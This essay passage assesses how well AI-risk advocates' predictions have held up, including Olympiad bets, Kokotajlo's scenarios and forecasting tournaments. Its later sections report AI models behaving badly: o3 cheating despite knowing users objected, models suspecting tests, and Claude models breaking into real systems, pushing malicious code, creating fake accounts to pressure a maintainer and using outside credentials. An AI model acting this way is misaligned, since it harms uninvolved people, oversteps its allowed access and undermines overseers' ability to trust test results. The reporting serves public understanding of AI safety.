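Some of the probability estimates could depend less on the advocate's own judgment. Benthall, who admits to perhaps benefiting from fear of AI, points out that many extinction scenarios rest on facts from other fields. For example, virologists, who were studying viruses long before language models existed, are the people to ask whether anyone could engineer a virus that kills everybody. An advocate who took that part of the estimate from them would have less room for motivated judgment. Virologists couldn't say what goals an AI would have, but they could narrow the range for the part that concerns viruses.

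Race science also lasted so long partly because most of the experts judging it shared the same bias. Opinion on AI is divided, and people with opposite motives can expose weak points in each other's arguments, but their biases won't necessarily cancel out. The ordinary average of the 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent from the follow-up study is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean, which people often use for quantities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5 per cent. Choosing between the two is another judgment, and someone who already wants a high or low estimate can choose the average that favours it.

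## What AI risk advocates predicted and what happened

Nobody can check whether 40 per cent was the right figure for one of Carlsmith's steps. But AI risk advocates have also made many predictions that have since come true or failed, and a good record on those would be some reason to trust their judgment on open questions.

A record of predictions is easy to score unfairly. Each prediction needs a date, because "AI will become dangerous" can always come true later. It should also have a stated probability, so that a cautious guess doesn't count the same as a confident one. The scorer has to include forgotten predictions too. Someone who makes 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one right, and will seem far-sighted if people remember only that one. Some questions are harder than others, so a score means little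 until other forecasters have answered the same ones.

Someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI will become capable may still be wrong about how it will misbehave, or about whether the misbehaviour will end in catastrophe.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, about whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's odds as at least 16 per cent and his own as 8 per cent. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also made forecasts on this subject. In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano conceded.

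The table scores each forecast by its squared difference from the outcome (its Brier score), so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader commenting on Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 | 0.090 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |

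Yudkowsky did better than Christiano and both tournament groups, but all of them thought gold was unlikely. A forecast of 50 per cent would have beaten theirs, with a Brier score of 0.25. The reader who did best gave 30 per cent and called it "just an intuition".

One event proves very little, since Christiano would have lost about one time in twelve even if the true chance had been exactly 8 per cent. Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano thought an even smaller change might be reasonable, since neither had considered the question carefully.

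The results also depended partly on which problems happened to be chosen. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that both systems solved the same five problems, which were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had managed. Christiano had given an AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, and in 2025 neither system solved it.

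### Yudkowsky's early dates

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined more of Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel thinks the risk from AI deserves extremely serious attention, but he argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more weight than the views of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He acknowledges that he selected Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a complete list would make the record look better.

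In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive "no later than 2010" and to cause human extinction by default. He wanted superintelligence soon partly because he thought only a superintelligence could prevent this. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

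Both predictions failed. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, but anyone who had assumed that the world would carry on as before would have done better. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel still counts the nanotechnology forecast because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later view that AI, another new technology, is about to kill everyone.

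Yudkowsky was nearly 30 when he debated Robin Hanson in 2008, so youth is a weaker excuse for what he said there. He imagined a few programmers with some deep insights creating "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI clever enough to reprogram itself and soon surpass everyone else. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more. AI has since advanced mainly because large companies trained systems on huge amounts of data with huge numbers of chips, and these companies have sold many intermediate versions to the public. Hanson was closer to the truth, though he also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel considers a clear dead end.

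The mistaken prediction of a sudden leap matters more than the early dates, because the leap was a central premise of the case for AI risk at the time. People would have no time to correct a system that overtook everyone within days, but they have more chances to notice what is going wrong if many companies improve their systems over years. Anyone whose estimate of the danger relied on the leap should have lowered that estimate or found other support for it.

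One of Garfinkel's critics replied that a mixed record is unavoidable for people who think about new subjects, since only those who never make bold claims can avoid getting some wrong. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky as a source of ideas. Garfinkel answered that he was asking how much weight to give Yudkowsky's probabilities, which is a separate question.

Another commenter showed why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by an engineered pandemic helps in only one possible future in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50 per cent, it helps in more than half of them. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel said that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

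### Whether AI would understand what people want

Advocates still disagree about whether they ever made one particular prediction. Yudkowsky once wrote about a genie that is asked to get somebody's mother out of a building and does it by throwing her out. Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom floods the room because he told it only to fill a cauldron, and said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic".

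In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that such stories now looked less plausible, because GPT-4 usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an ordinary person. MIRI had described two difficulties, specifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and Barnett argued that the first now looked much easier than MIRI had suggested. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

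Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of, and that he had always thought the hard part was shaping its goals. But in a passage Barnett quotes, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people in general science.

Scoring predictions can't settle this argument, because neither side made any with dates and odds. The concession does show that the expected order of events was wrong. This is good news, because developers got years to work with systems that understand ordinary instructions.

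It is less clear how much this helps. Barnett suggested that developers could ask a language model whether an outcome is good and be guided by its answers. One critic compared this to phoning a stranger for moral advice, which the caller need not follow. Others objected that a language model, unlike the stranger, could be part of the AI that makes the decision. OpenAI's o3 told testers that users wouldn't want it to cheat, and cheated anyway, which is a small example of the gap that Yudkowsky says he meant.

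### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has a much better record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each year until then. OpenAI later hired him. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Collier went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

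| What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies would get better answers from models by letting them work longer and in groups | Right. AI agents now work this way |
| AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recover training costs of over $100 million | Right |
| The United States would restrict China's access to chips in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| Hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Too low. More than a billion people use AI |
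| Researchers would test whether AIs turn treacherous when it pays, and people would argue about the results | Right |
| Companies would train agents on games such as *Diplomacy* | Wrong. They used coding, mathematics and web research |
| The chip shortage would ease in 2024 | Wrong |
| AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate political camps by 2026 | Mostly wrong |

This is impressive, especially because an early mistake in a connected story can spoil everything after it. But Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to most of it, and he helped grade it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the 2021 story "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but that blog's author has worked with Kokotajlo. Most of the correct predictions are about what AI would be able to do and how companies would use it. The story stops before anything catastrophic happens,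 so it doesn't test Kokotajlo's fears.

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), written with Alexander and colleagues, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming able to seize control from humanity. They later added a note saying that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, progress projected to take 12 months would take about 18. Counting every prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, would have given a mean of 75 per cent, but they used the lower figure because they thought it was more accurate. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

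The AI Futures Project's scenario underestimated how quickly AI revenue would grow. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The AI Futures Project admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because a METR study that found that AI slowed programmers down had not yet come out.

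In a similar essay from 2024, *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's major predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

### Forecasters who expected too little

People who expected slow progress have made worse forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has a stake in the answer. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Advances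 they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, yet AI reached 94 per cent by September. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had expected this in about 2054.

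Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that on the tournament's four questions about AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

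Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts made only a year ahead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were less accurate on a computer-use test, where they expected 60 per cent and AI scored 72.6. They missed by 20 points on a hacking test.

Looking only at the most prominent predictions gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and only the Olympiad gold had come true. Three of the four failures came from heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), published on the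 conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake and uses it to argue against "doomerism" in general. But Hinton was wrong about whether hospitals would still need radiologists, which depends on much more than whether a machine can read a scan.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output so far. The record therefore supports advocates who said that AI would soon be very capable, but gives much less support to anyone who expected it to transform the economy as quickly.

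Accurate forecasts of AI progress help to establish the first step of the AI risk argument, that people will build AI far more capable than themselves, but they don't show what such systems will do. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and many of the company leaders who expected rapid progress are eager to build the systems that Yudkowsky wants to ban.

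### Models that misbehaved

Advocates have also predicted how AI would misbehave, usually without dates or odds. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and people are watching, then stops behaving well once it is strong enough. Such an AI would have to notice when people were testing it.

Recent models notice, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment. A model could suspect a test without hiding bad intentions, and behave exactly as it would have anyway, but its suspicion makes good test results harder to interpret.

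In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide this.

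Bostrom feared that an AI would behave well in a test and badly in reality. In these cases a false belief about being in a test may have contributed to the bad behaviour, but it can't be the whole explanation. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, about a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, uninvolved person. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

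Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether they are better behaved in general or only when they suspect that somebody is checking.

These cases are good evidence for the argument's second step, that training does not reliably produce the intended goals, and much stronger evidence than the bicycle that rode in circles. They are weaker evidence for the third step. The models broke rules to finish tasks people had given them, and these reports show no sign that they were trying to avoid being switched off. Nothing so far has refuted LeCun's claim that AI won't want to dominate anybody.

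People also noticed and corrected the failures, though not always promptly. In one case from July, which Anthropic disclosed in October, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, but a more capable system could do much more in two months.

### How well alignment training works

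Training can carry good behaviour over to unfamiliar situations, and the outlook would be much worse if it never did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test where they faced the dilemma themselves, although the training had included no such cases. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wanted Claude to act and why.

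Training the models directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. The models scored better on that test but did no better in separate checks. A company that relied on the test alone could easily think it had fixed the problem.

Later models also show some improvement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested, and that suspicion could explain part of this fall, as it could for the fall in the attack rate. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

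Both advocates who say that training is unreliable and those who think researchers are learning to make it more reliable can cite this evidence. It is harder to reconcile with the most pessimistic view, that present methods teach a model only how to pass tests. None of the models in these experiments was a superintelligence, so MIRI can still say that the methods will fail when it matters most, a claim that nobody can test on a superintelligence before one exists.

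### Predictions of catastrophe

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is one of the few predictions of human extinction whose date has passed. Most estimates of extinction risk from AI cover the rest of this century, so human survival to date is almost no evidence about which of them are right.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on easier, short-term questions with their estimates of extinction risk. On the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament whose outcomes were known, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. There was almost no correlation between how accurate people were and how likely they thought extinction was, so short-term accuracy was little help in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust.

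Neither advocates' success in predicting capabilities nor the failed prophecies of the 1990s can prove whether advocates are right about extinction. Readers have to rely on the arguments and on other people's judgment.

### Who changed their minds

Someone who follows the evidence should sometimes become less worried, and by that standard Yudkowsky's record is poor. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was almost certain of it, even though the basement project he had imagined looked less and less likely. He became more worried partly because he regards the success of deep learning, the method behind today's models, as a "huge update against alignment success", since nobody can easily see how such a system reaches its decisions. He counts the importance of language models as only a small update in the other direction.

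That reason is respectable, since researchers do understand these systems badly. But systems that understand ordinary language arrived earlier than MIRI expected, and progress was more gradual than Yudkowsky had predicted. Both should have been encouraging. Garfinkel complains that when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly asks why he took so long to become afraid of AI, and doesn't ask why his dates were wrong.

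Christiano did better by writing down in advance what he would conclude if he lost. If an AI won an Olympiad gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 per cent to 50. This made it harder to explain the loss away afterwards.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly and in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029, well after the 2027 date in the project's scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* after new models did better than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier method, based on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete,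 had "huge weaknesses", and they added two other methods.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the effect of AI on its own development five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR is very uncertain about its estimate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

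Frequent changes can also protect a forecaster, who can point to whichever version turned out best. Scoring each version as of the day it appeared prevents this. The November forecast is that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will probably reach a point during 2027 where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
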